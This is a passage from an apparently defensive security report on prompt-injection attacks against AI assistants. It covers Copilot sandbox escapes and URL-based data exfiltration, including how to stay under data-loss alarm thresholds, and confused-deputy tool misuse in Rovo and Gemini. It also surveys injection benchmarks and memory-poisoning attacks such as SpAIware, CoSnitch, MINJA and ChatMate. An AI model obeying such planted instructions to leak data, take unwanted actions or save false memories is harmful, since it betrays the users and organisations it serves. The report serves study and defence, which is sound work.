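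Copilot's code interpreter can write and run Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems. Antipov reports that Microsoft's documentation guaranteed no network traffic into or out of the sandbox. Cato's researchers got around the restriction and had a program send data straight to an outside server. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, though nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

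| Route | Catalogue number | CVSS score | Date of Microsoft's fix, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 8.6, up from 7.4 | 17 September |
| Link in a saved file | CVE-2026-124132 | No confirmed public score | 11 November |
| Image through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | No confirmed public score | 15 November |

These details come from press coverage of Cato's disclosure. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) matches each number to its route and date, and *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) gives the same three dates. *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正* (三村, 2026) reports that Microsoft announced fixes for 18 flaws in its cloud services on 17 September, including information leaks in Copilot. This fits the date for the code interpreter but does not confirm it.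 Faisal notes that two of the three catalogue entries were still marked "reserved" when the story came out, so they had no public description to check against Cato's.

Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the code interpreter, depending on when in the reporting period Cato described the flaw, and 12 to 16 weeks to fix the Bing route. According to Faisal, Microsoft tells customers in its advisory that they don't need to do anything, and Cato knows of no affected customers.

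Cato concludes, in a line Faisal quotes, that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells products that protect companies' use of AI, so it benefits from that conclusion, but the facts give it some support. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of the three attacks, and two of the routes used abilities unrelated to displaying an answer (saving files and running code). Each repair blocked one route, but Copilot still treated text from strangers as part of its task.

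Finding these ways to get data out may also be getting easier. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can use agents in the same way.

### How much fits in a web address?

Browsers and servers limit the length of a web address, but nearly all accept at least 2,000 characters. Addresses can't contain spaces, line breaks or many other characters, so an attacker who wants data to arrive intact usually has it encoded first. The usual encoding, Base64, turns every three bytes, or three characters of plain English text, into four characters. One variant uses only characters that are safe in web addresses.

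If each address has room for L characters of encoded data, it carries 3L/4 bytes. A document of S bytes therefore needs

number of requests = S ÷ (3L/4), rounded up

With 2,000 characters, each request carries 1,500 bytes, or roughly 250 words of English.

| What the attacker takes | Size in bytes | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| A six-digit login code | 6 | 1 |
| A 200-word email | about 1,200 | 1 |
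| A report | 30,000 | 20 |
| A slide presentation | 5,000,000 | 3,334 |

Many servers accept longer addresses. With 8,000 characters, the report would need only five requests.

The table assumes that the attacker wants exact copies. To send the whole report, the model would have to write 40,000 characters of encoded text without a mistake, and an answer with 20 images would look strange. It is much easier to have the model choose what to send. EchoLeak's email made Copilot pick out the most sensitive details in its context, and a few sentences about a planned takeover fit into one request. Short items may not need base64. In Taler's demonstration, the email title went into the address as ordinary words joined by underscores.

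Login codes are the smallest item in the table but can be among the most valuable, since Taler points out that an attacker can use them to take over accounts. They usually expire within minutes, and an attacker who plants an email can't choose when an employee will ask a question that retrieves it. SearchLeak is better suited to stealing these codes because the attacker decides when to send the link, and the theft begins as soon as the victim clicks.

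ReLeak's code-interpreter route avoids most of these limits. A program encodes data without copying errors, and if it has network access, it can send the data in a request body, which can hold far more than a URL.

Many companies run software that raises an alarm when a computer sends an unusual amount of data to an unfamiliar site. This might catch someone copying an entire archive, but not someone who takes only the few most valuable items. The report's 20 requests add up to about 40,000 characters, and the login code is only eight. If the alarm goes off at 10 megabytes a day, the report uses 0.4% of that limit, so an attacker could take nearly 250 such reports a day without setting it off.

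The alarm may also miss the theft because it monitors the wrong connection. When data left through Teams or Bing, the employee's computer contacted only Microsoft, as it does all day, and Microsoft's servers contacted the attacker. With ReLeak's saved files and code interpreter, the theft happened entirely on Microsoft's side, so the outgoing request never appeared on the company's network. Blocking known malicious sites at the company's firewall would have failed for the same reason.

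The content of a request can be better evidence of a leak than its size. For SearchLeak, ThaiCERT recommends looking for search links with unusual parameters and for abnormal connections to Bing's image features. Even a single small request to Bing's image search is suspicious if it contains an outside address with a long string of apparent nonsense in it. A company can look for such requests only if it inspects its employees' encrypted web traffic, and it still has to rely on Microsoft to notice requests that start on Microsoft's own servers.

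### Is "zero-click" a fair name?

The term comes from attacks on phones, in which a message could compromise the device as soon as it arrived. But the emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak, like other planted documents, have no effect until the assistant retrieves them to answer a question. Reddy and Gujral therefore assume that EchoLeak's victim uses Copilot at least occasionally.

Press accounts differed on how much the attack depends on the user. Fortune correctly explained that the user doesn't have to click anything or interact with a message. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that attackers could take data "without relying on specific user behavior", which goes too far, since what the user asks determines whether Copilot retrieves the email.

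Over time the difference shrinks. If each question has probability p of retrieving the email and making the model act on it, the chance of at least one success in n questions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, the attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 questions, which somebody who asks five questions every working day reaches in four weeks. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but real ones aren't. An employee who works on the email's subject might trigger the attack on the first day, and one who never asks about that subject might never trigger it.

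Official severity scores have the same problem. CVSS 3.1, the version in common use, classifies the user interaction an attack needs as either "none" or "required". In the formula, "none" multiplies part of the score by 0.85 and "required" by 0.62. For a flaw that anybody can easily exploit over the internet, and that exposes data without altering or disabling anything, the totals round up to 7.5 and 6.5, the two scores that SearchLeak received. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* confirms that Microsoft gave 6.5 because the victim has to act, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave 7.5 because it judged that no interaction was necessary. Microsoft was right, since SearchLeak doesn't start until somebody clicks the link.

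The revised score for ReLeak's code interpreter fits the same pattern. If a flaw like this also crosses a security boundary, as a sandbox escape does, the formula gives 7.4 with user interaction and 8.6 without. Microsoft may therefore have first counted the employee's question as user interaction and later decided not to, although this is only an inference from the scores.

CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, has a third answer, "passive", for attacks that need only ordinary, involuntary participation by the user. This describes EchoLeak, GeminiJack and ReLeak better than either of the older answers. "Zero-click" is still a fair name for them if it means the victim makes no mistake. Training staff not to click strange links would have helped against SearchLeak, but training can't prevent the other three attacks in the same way, because staff have to ask the assistant questions to use it.

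## What can injected instructions make the assistant's tools do?

An assistant with tools can do harm without leaking any data. It can email a fraudulent link to a whole department, delete records, give a stranger access to a system or, if it controls a house, open the windows. The software that carries out these actions normally checks only whether the user has permission for them, and the user usually does.

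### Why the access checks pass

The programmer Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in a 1988 article about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the computer's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

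An assistant that follows a planted document is in much the same position.

Suppose an outsider files a help-desk ticket about a jammed printer. Below the complaint, the outsider adds instructions for the assistant to email the user's whole department a link to a new sign-in page that the outsider set up to collect passwords. Three weeks later, Maria asks the assistant about a paper jam.

| What happens | What the software checks | Result |
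|---|---|---|
| The outsider files the ticket | May customers file tickets? | Yes |
| The assistant searches for paper jams and gets the ticket | May Maria read old tickets? | Yes |
| The model outputs an email call with the link and 40 addresses | May the assistant send email for Maria? | Yes |
| The mail server accepts the messages | Did they come from the help desk's mailbox? | Yes |

All four answers are correct, but none of the checks tests whether Maria wanted the emails sent, and the tool call contains nothing that would show this. Her colleagues receive genuine emails from their own help desk, and the log records that the assistant sent them during Maria's session.

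Vendors often present such checks as a safety feature. In *New 'Rovo: Atlassian's Secure AI Architecture Whitepaper v2'*, Atlassian's chief information security officer, David Cross, writes that the company's assistant works while "always respecting the user's permissions". This is useful because it limits an attacker to what the person asking could do, but the limit depends on who asks. A planted instruction to change access rights does nothing when Maria's question retrieves it, but may work when an administrator's question does.

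### Rovo opens an address it has just written

Rovo is the AI assistant from Atlassian, which makes the task and ticket tracker Jira and the company wiki Confluence. Rovo can also search connected services such as Slack and Google Drive. Two security companies published attacks on it in August 2026.

In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a backlog management guide that contains hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as it should. Following the hidden instructions, it then adds its findings to the end of a web address on the attacker's site and opens that address with its web tool. The attacker reads the tickets in the site's log. Someone who reopens the chat later sees sensible suggestions for the tickets and no trace of the theft.

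The EchoLeak and SearchLeak attacks on Microsoft's Copilot needed a browser to request an image. Here the assistant makes the request itself, with a tool it has for legitimate reasons. The flaw is that the tool opens any address, including one the model has just composed. The theft depends on this, because the attacker can't write an address in advance that contains the text of a ticket they have never seen. PromptArmor found no check for addresses composed by the model.

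Administrators can turn off web search for the whole organisation, but the attack still worked when they did. According to PromptArmor, turning it off removes the search tool but leaves the tool that opens the results. An administrator could easily have expected otherwise, because Atlassian's announcement of web search for Rovo's agents said they would "stay strictly internal" if an administrator disabled it. Atlassian's help page, *Manage web access for Rovo*, warns that connected apps have separate settings and may still work, but The Hacker News (2026) points out that the page doesn't cover addresses the assistant composes and opens on its own. ReLeak's code interpreter also didn't work as documented.

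So far only PromptArmor has reported getting past the setting. Its published example puts the instructions in an uploaded file, but PromptArmor says they could also be in support tickets, web pages or connected services.

### RovoBlast and Atlassian's response

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes the other attack. As in SearchLeak, the instructions were in a link, and Rovo ran them as the signed-in user's own request, without a warning. The attacker didn't need to know which company the victim worked for, because Atlassian's site filled in the user's default organisation if the link left it blank.

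Varonis pointed to ResearchAgent, a Rovo tool that browses websites over many steps without asking the user, as a way to get data out. Varonis's demonstrations took Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint files. A researcher using the name loacker reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for people who find bugs, and received $6,000. The researcher's report, *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, includes a demonstration in which Rovo put a private API key, a password that programs use, into the address of an image.

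| | PromptArmor's attack | RovoBlast |
|---|---|---|
| Where the instructions are | In a file or other content that Rovo reads | In a link |
| What the victim does | Gives Rovo the file and asks for routine work | Clicks the link |
| What carries the data out | The tool for opening addresses | ResearchAgent, or a request for an image |
| Status on 8 August 2026 | No confirmed fix | Fixed on 8 July |

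Atlassian repaired RovoBlast on its own servers in July, and the person who reported it confirmed that the repair worked. PromptArmor reported its attack on 23 May and got a case number two days later. It sent reminders in June and July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August. As of 8 August, The Hacker News had found no sign of a fix for PromptArmor's attack. Neither company's account makes clear whether the RovoBlast repair affected instructions in documents, and neither reports that anyone used the attacks on a real organisation.

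In *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, an Atlassian spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the company was helping customers set up protective controls and investing in "additional solutions". The spokesperson compared the attack to phishing and advised customers to check that anything they put into Atlassian's apps comes from a trusted source, but announced no fix for injected content.

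That advice is reasonable for a file from the internet, but it's much less useful to a help desk, which has to take tickets from people it doesn't know. Atlassian Community's *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* may also have reassured Atlassian's customers. Its short answer is "No", on the grounds that Rovo filters and scans a file before the model sees it. PromptArmor's demonstration is good evidence against that answer.

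Companies can restrict Rovo to particular apps, and on some plans to particular groups of staff. But The Hacker News notes that if a site runs several Jira products, blocking Rovo in one leaves its search and chat available as long as Rovo is still switched on in another.

### A meeting invitation that opens the windows

Both Rovo attacks used tools to steal data. Injected instructions can also make an assistant take actions that don't themselves steal data, such as sending phishing links, as GPT-4o did in the Enron email experiment. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) report the widest range of such actions in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, in which they used their own accounts to attack three versions of Google's Gemini assistant.

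The planted document was usually a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. An attacker needed only the victim's email address, as long as the victim's calendar accepted invitations from strangers. When the victim asked Gemini about the week's events, Gemini read the titles.

Gemini splits its work among agents for the calendar, email, smart-home devices and so on. A central model, the orchestrator, decides which agent to call. As a precaution, Google had prevented agents from starting one another and kept each agent's context separate. But the calendar agent had to pass its output, including the titles, to the orchestrator. The planted text contained an instruction for Gemini to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then use the smart-home agent. By then the text was in the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator could call any agent.

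Nassi and colleagues used this method to open a flat's windows, switch on its boiler and turn on its lights. Other titles made Gemini delete a random calendar event or add new ones. On Android phones, Gemini could also start other apps. One invitation made it open a web page, which revealed the user's rough location and began downloading a file. Another made it open a Zoom link, which streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting. Zoom already had permission to use the camera, so the harm went beyond what Gemini's own tools could do.

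Nassi and colleagues count 14 attack scenarios, although one of them, disinformation through Gemini's saved memory, comes from someone else's earlier demonstration. They rate 73% of the threats as high risk or worse, but their list shows ten out of 14, or 71%. Each rating combines the damage an attack would do with a likelihood score, which averages six marks for factors such as equipment, expertise and preparation time. Most of the attacks get a very high likelihood score because they need only a laptop, ordinary computing skills and less than a day's work. The score therefore measures how easy an attack is to attempt rather than how often it succeeds.

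Google received the findings in February 2025. In a statement that June, it described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. It also said it had sped up its defences in response. These defences include better detection of injected text, stricter handling of web addresses and more requests for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions.

### How benchmarks count a harmful action

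Researchers build benchmarks to measure how often a model follows injected instructions, which demonstrations can't show. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that they can run on any model. Two benchmarks from 2024 have shaped most later work.

In InjecAgent, Zhan, Liang and colleagues combined 17 ordinary user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Each case starts after the model has called one tool and received a result containing the attacker's instruction. Some instructions are meant to do direct harm, such as giving someone permanent access to a house through its smart lock, and the attack succeeds if the model calls the tool that would do it. Others are meant to steal data, and the attack succeeds only if the model makes both of the calls required, one to fetch the data and one to send it.

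The tools in InjecAgent don't run, so a successful attack is just a tool call written as text. The benchmark also doesn't record whether the assistant completes the user's own request.

AgentDojo, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, has working tools in four simulated settings: an office, a workplace chat, a travel agency and a bank. It contains 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, and each security test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. The agent can take as many steps as it needs, and its tool calls change the simulated data. A program then checks that data, for example to see whether money has gone to the attacker's account. AgentDojo reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and how often it carries out the attacker's goal. The task counts are needed because an agent that refuses to do anything gets a perfect security score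 without being useful.

Both benchmarks put the attacker's text where the agent should find it while doing the user's task, so they don't test retrieval. They also don't track whether an instruction carries over from one conversation to the next, and they include no person who could approve or stop an action. They score each attack as either a success or a failure, so sending an unwanted email counts the same as emptying a bank account.

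The models that the two teams first tested are obsolete, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 followed the injected instructions in 24% of InjecAgent's cases. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) takes this figure as a starting point.

### Does it matter when the instruction arrives?

InjecAgent always puts the attacker's text in the first tool result, but Rashidi varied its position. Rashidi's study has 20 scenarios, four in each of five categories: stealing calendar data, redirecting email, stealing files, changing access rights and deleting data. In each scenario, an agent should call three tools in order, such as a file search, a file reader and a note writer. "Depth" is the position in this sequence of the call whose result contains the injected text. An attack succeeds if the attacker's target, such as an email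 address or a file path, appears in the arguments of a call that would take an action.

The main results are for GPT-4o mini:

| Depth | Agent reached the text | Agent obeyed, once it had | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The success rate is again the probability that the agent reads the injected text times the probability that it then obeys, and it falls mostly because the agent reads the text less often. For example, when asked which meetings were scheduled for the week, the agent read the calendar and answered without opening the contact list, which contained the injected text. No scenario needs a fourth or fifth call, so the last two rows are close to meaningless. The agent also seems to obey less often later in a task, but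 this is based on seven trials at each of depths 2 and 3.

An agent that must read a file before answering is exposed for longer. In the file-stealing scenarios, the attack worked in two of four trials at depth 1 and three of four at depth 2. For a document assistant, the first position matters most because its first call is usually the search that returns the planted ticket.

Rashidi then kept the text at depth 1 and changed its wording. A plain request worked in 25% of trials, one presented as helpful to the user in 55%, one claiming authority in 60%, and one assigning the agent a new role in 75%. With 20 trials for each wording, none of the differences from the authority version was statistically significant. Limiting the agent to three, five or seven turns made almost no difference.

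Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic, never obeyed the injected instructions at any depth. At depth 1, it used no tools in nine of the 20 scenarios, so it couldn't have read the injected text. In the other 11, it used a tool and ignored the instruction. Rashidi predicts that its attack success rate would move towards GPT-4o mini's if it had to use tools every time, but those 11 scenarios suggest the opposite. Rashidi is right, though, that an agent can get a low attack success rate by doing very little, which is why AgentDojo's separate score for usefulness is valuable.

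This is a small study by one author, and it used simulated tools. It measured a rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. A software error kept the injected text from reaching the agent in five combinations of scenario and depth, so some of the rates may be too low.

Rashidi suggests that safety training makes models reluctant to take destructive actions, because no wording of the injected instructions succeeded in two of the four deletion scenarios, but the paper's own counts contradict this. Two of the wordings succeeded in three of the four scenarios, so the attack must have worked in at least one of the two where it reportedly never did. These counts are a reason not to rely on a model to refuse deletions.

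### Which actions can be undone?

Nassi and colleagues rate an action's operational impact by how easily the user can reverse it. The impact is "minor" if reversing the action is easy, "moderate" if it takes some effort, "severe" if it takes a lot, and "critical" if the user loses a capability altogether, for example because an attacker has taken over the account. They also rate financial, safety and privacy damage, and use the worst of the four ratings as the overall rating.

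| What Gemini did | Operational impact | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a calendar event | Minor | Minor |
| Switched on the boiler | Minor | Moderate |
| Opened the windows | Minor | Critical |
| Streamed video of the user | Minor | Critical |

All four actions are equally easy to reverse, since the user can put the event back, switch off the boiler, shut the windows or leave the Zoom call. But the harm can remain if a burglar has already climbed in through the windows, and the attacker keeps whatever the camera showed. The deleted event may be rated too low for the same reason, because putting it back is pointless if the user notices only after the meeting.

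The severity depends heavily on how long the change goes unnoticed. The clearest case is a change of access rights, which an administrator can cancel in seconds. If the administrator does so within a minute, the stranger may not have had time to sign in. After three weeks, the company has to find out everything the account read or altered, and may never be sure it has found it all.

Injected actions are hard to notice because they happen under the user's own name and, as Varonis points out, look like ordinary work done with the assistant's help. Nassi and colleagues recommend that an assistant report each action it has taken and offer a button to reverse it. This can't prevent the first harm, but it could cut the time it takes to notice an attack from weeks to minutes if people read the reports.

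The number of changes also affects how hard they are to undo. Restoring one wiki page from its history is easy. But if an assistant has changed the priority of 400 tickets and staff have since edited half of them, restoring the old versions would erase the staff's work, so somebody has to go through the tickets one at a time.

Of the actions the help desk's own tools allow, sending email is the hardest to undo. A company can delete a message from its employees' mailboxes before they open it, but it can't reliably retrieve one sent to an outside address. If the assistant could delete files, that would be comparably hard to undo unless the company already had backups that the assistant had no permission to change or delete.

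## How can an injected instruction outlast the conversation it arrived in?

Undoing what an assistant did doesn't remove the instruction behind it. If the help desk repairs a damaged wiki page but leaves the planted ticket in its files, the next question about printers can cause the same damage. An instruction can also survive in the assistant's persistent memory, in saved conversations, or on a server that the assistant keeps contacting.

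| Where the instruction is | What sets it off again | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted document | A question that retrieves it | Deleting the document and its chunks in the search index |
| Persistent memory | Any new conversation, or one related to the note | Deleting the note |
| Saved conversation history | Reopening the conversation, or software that searches or summarises old ones | Deleting the conversation and any summary of it |
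| Remote server | A request from the assistant to the attacker's address | Blocking the address and deleting whatever sends the assistant there |

The search index keeps its own copy of each document's text, so the assistant can still retrieve a ticket deleted from the ticket system until the index deletes its copy too. A reply that quotes the ticket is a separate document with its own chunks.

A language model doesn't remember earlier exchanges by itself, so when an employee reopens an old chat, the software sends the earlier messages to the model again, often including the passages it retrieved at the time. A ticket can therefore still be in the model's context after the company has deleted it. Deleting the chat may not be enough either. OpenAI, quoted in Masterhacks' *Vulnerabilidad de ChatGPT en macOS*, says that deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't delete the memories saved from it.

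### How a note gets into memory

Memory poisoning takes four steps. At the help desk, it could go like this:

1. **Reading.** Maria asks about a paper jam, and the assistant retrieves a planted ticket. Below the complaint is an instruction to remember a false address for payment queries.
2. **Writing.** The model outputs a call to its memory tool, and the software saves the note. Maria gets a correct answer about the paper jam.
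3. **Loading.** Three weeks later, Maria starts a new conversation about an unpaid invoice. The software adds her saved notes to the context.
4. **Acting.** The model tells Maria to write to the attacker's address.

By the last step, the ticket is no longer in the context and may no longer exist. The model receives the address as part of its notes about Maria rather than as text from a stranger. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that current agents have no robust way to track where a note came from and treat it as trusted knowledge once they load it.

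Planted text can end up in an assistant's memory without ordering the assistant to save it. Many operators instruct their assistants to save whatever seems relevant, which may include a false statement about company policy. Some software also summarises long or finished conversations into memory, and a claim that appears several times is more likely to survive the summary because it looks important. Agents that turn completed tasks into reusable procedures can save an attacker's step along with the genuine ones.

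The chance that the whole attack works is

P(success) = P(saved) × P(loaded, once saved) × P(acted on, once loaded)

The attacker needs to get the note saved only once, but the assistant may load it many times.

### SpAIware

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injected instruction could persist across ChatGPT conversations. His Embrace The Red blog post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how a web page made the Mac version of ChatGPT save an instruction to add an image to its answers. The image's address contained the conversation. Each new chat loaded the instruction, so the attacker kept receiving what the user typed and what ChatGPT answered.

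OpenAI had known about data theft through images since April 2023. That December it began checking addresses, but the check ran in the app on the user's device, and the Mac and Android apps released in 2024 didn't have it. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that web pages could write false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June, Rehberger sent a demonstration that combined the false memory with the data theft. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September.

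The fix blocked only the images. Rehberger warned that a web page or document could still make ChatGPT save whatever the attacker wanted, so a saved note could still cause false answers in every later chat. It could also leak data again if somebody found another way to send the data out. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later demonstration of this, in which a shared file put an instruction into ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT carried out the instruction before answering each question, which again caused a continuing leak.

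### CoSnitch, and why a new password doesn't help

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports a memory flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, instructions hidden in the page could make it save a note to its memory while showing the user an ordinary summary. In one test, the note made Copilot tell the user that a known software flaw posed no risk.

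The note survived a password change, the ending of all sessions and the re-enrolment of the user's device. These are standard responses to a stolen account and work by locking out an intruder, but this attack does not require anybody to sign in as the victim. The note is part of the account's own data, so Copilot loads it when the owner signs in with the new password. Varonis calls the note permanent, meaning it has no expiry date and stays until the user finds it in the memory settings and deletes it.

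Varonis told Microsoft about the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives the catalogue number as CVE-2026-24301 and the severity as 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading that enterprise customers were unaffected and nobody had to do anything, according to Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026). TechRadar could not establish how the repair works. This matters for anybody who already had a poisoned note, because a repair that only stops new notes would leave the old ones in place.

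Varonis saw no evidence that attackers had used CoSnitch. This is less reassuring than usual because Varonis also reports that the memory write left no log entry that security software would flag.

### Instructions that arrive later

A planted instruction can also be very short if it makes the assistant fetch the rest from a server. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes such an attack on Copilot Personal. As in SearchLeak, the victim clicked a link that contained a prompt. The prompt made Copilot request a page from the attacker's server, and the page contained the next question, such as where the user lived. Copilot put its answer into the address of its next request, the server replied with another question, and so on.

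The server could choose each question based on the previous answers. Anyone who inspected the link would have seen only the first step, so they couldn't have worked out what the attacker took. The exchange continued after the victim closed the Copilot tab, because the signed-in session remained valid. Microsoft's safeguard against putting private data into web addresses covered only the first request. Windows Central (2026) reports that Varonis disclosed the attack to Microsoft in August 2025 and that a fix was in place by 13 January 2026. Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected.

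*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes ChatMate, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which researchers at the data-security company Rubrik hid instructions in a document. When a user asked Copilot about the document, Copilot ran the attacker's code in its code interpreter. The code broke out of the interpreter's sandbox and opened a connection to the attacker, who could then type prompts into the victim's assistant, read the full answers and decide what to ask next.

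Lahav calls this the first documented case of "remote prompt execution", a category that Rubrik defined itself, and acknowledges that Reprompt used a closely related loop. Reprompt used Copilot's ordinary ability to open web pages, whereas ChatMate had to break through a security boundary. Callahan, reporting for Forkast, identifies the flaw in that boundary as CVE-2026-32193, a path traversal error in Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service, which runs software in isolated containers. Such an error lets a program reach files outside the folder it should stay in. Microsoft patched the flaw in June 2026 and paid a $48,000 reward.

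The patch closed one way out of the sandbox. Within about two months, Cato's researchers reported another as part of ReLeak.

Neither attack needed persistent memory, so ending the session or the connection would stop it. An attack that also used persistent memory would be harder to remove. Rehberger pointed out that a poisoned memory could tell the assistant to check a web page, which the attacker could then edit to give it new instructions. Deleting the page's text from a chat would not stop this, because the note would still be in memory.

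### AgentPoison, MINJA and the effect of genuine memories

In AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, the attacker writes malicious records directly into an agent's memory or document store. Each record pairs a trigger phrase with the action the attacker wants, and the agent retrieves the record when a later request contains that phrase. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) notes that this assumes the attacker has unusually strong access. At the help desk, that assumption is more realistic for the document store, which takes tickets from anybody, than for the memory.

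MINJA, by contrast, requires only an ordinary user's access. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that save past questions and the reasoning used to answer them in a memory shared by all users, then use them as examples for later questions. In the medical version, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a false explanation that A's data is now under patient B's number. The agent follows this explanation in its reasoning and saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the explanation, until the memory contains an ordinary-looking question about A, answered with B's data. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves this example and copies its reasoning.

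Dong and colleagues tested agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions. Across all three, they got malicious records into memory 98.2% of the time, and the agents produced the intended wrong reasoning 76.8% of the time.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the medical attack and varied what the memory already contained. When the memory started empty, two attack queries left it with only malicious records, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When the memory started with six genuine records, two of them about the same patient, only two of the eight records were malicious, and the success rate fell to 6.67% with GPT-4o mini and zero with Llama.

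The agent retrieved the three records whose wording was closest to the question, and genuine records about the patient often matched it more closely than the malicious ones. When the agent retrieved ten records, the attack's success rate with GPT-4o mini rose to 38%. By then the memory held six genuine and four malicious records, so the agent was reading all of it.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult against a hospital system with millions of records. Their evidence is thin for such a broad claim. They tested only one pair of patients, and although they describe 50 versions of the attack, the 6.67% rate they report can't come from exactly 50 trials.

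### Poisoned notes among genuine ones

A larger experiment found that genuine notes gave little protection. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, and tested whether six recent models saved a false note about the user, using 700 combinations of document and note. To test the later steps with equal numbers for each model, they put poisoned notes into a memory that also held genuine ones and started new conversations. A separate language model chose which notes to load.

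The software loaded the poisoned note 90–98% of the time when the new conversation was about the same subject, and 3–18% of the time when the subject was unrelated. Once a note was in the context of a related task, it changed the assistant's actions in 60–89% of tests involving tools and its replies in 42–85% of ordinary conversations.

The complete sequence succeeded on related subjects 41% to 74% of the time for notes about how the assistant should talk or what the user preferred, and 3% to 66% of the time for notes about using tools. The low end of the tool range is consistent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 saving only 6.5% of such notes when it managed its own memory, while GPT-5.4 saved 97%. On unrelated subjects, the sequence never succeeded more than 5% of the time.

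Sunil and colleagues' result probably differs because genuine records about the same patient competed for three places in their medical test. The agent in that test compared only spelling. A model that picks notes by meaning would probably load a poisoned note if nothing else covered the subject. The number of unrelated genuine notes would then matter little, just as the size of the document collection made no visible difference to Chang and colleagues' attacks on retrieval.

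Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked, so the counts show that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how common it is.

### Why agents differ

Two further studies tested agents that work with files and tools on the user's computer. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 cases on one model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested three Chinese models in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*. They hid a rule in quiz questions that made the agent leak data during later office tasks, for example by adding the attacker to a calendar event. The last column of the table is approximate because it is the product of the two columns before it.

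| Study | Agent | Saved | Acted on later, once saved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | 6% |
| Dash and colleagues | Hermes | 67% | 65% | 43% |
| Huang and colleagues | OpenClaw | 74% | 56% | 41% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Code | 67% | 82% | 55% |

Hermes puts its saved memory into the context at the start of every session. In Dash and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw loaded memories only when the model searched for them, which helps explain why it acted on so few. But OpenClaw did much worse in Huang and colleagues' study, so its design alone doesn't make it safe. That study always followed up with a task that matched the saved rule, which gave the attack the best chance of working.

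Watching the first conversation won't reliably catch the attack. With the model Qwen3-Max, Claude Code leaked data in only 6% of the conversations in which it read the planted text, but in 70% of later ones that began with a poisoned memory. Claude Code saved the rule more often from plain-text sources (91%) than from PDFs (62%) or images (48%).

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed the planted text before the second session. In one example, an imported note changes who should receive expense payments. After the note is deleted, the agent still names the wrong company in its next expense summary. Once a rule was in memory, OpenClaw and Claude Code followed it in 59–76% of cases. The test made saving easier than usual, because the user's request asked the agent to adopt a working convention.

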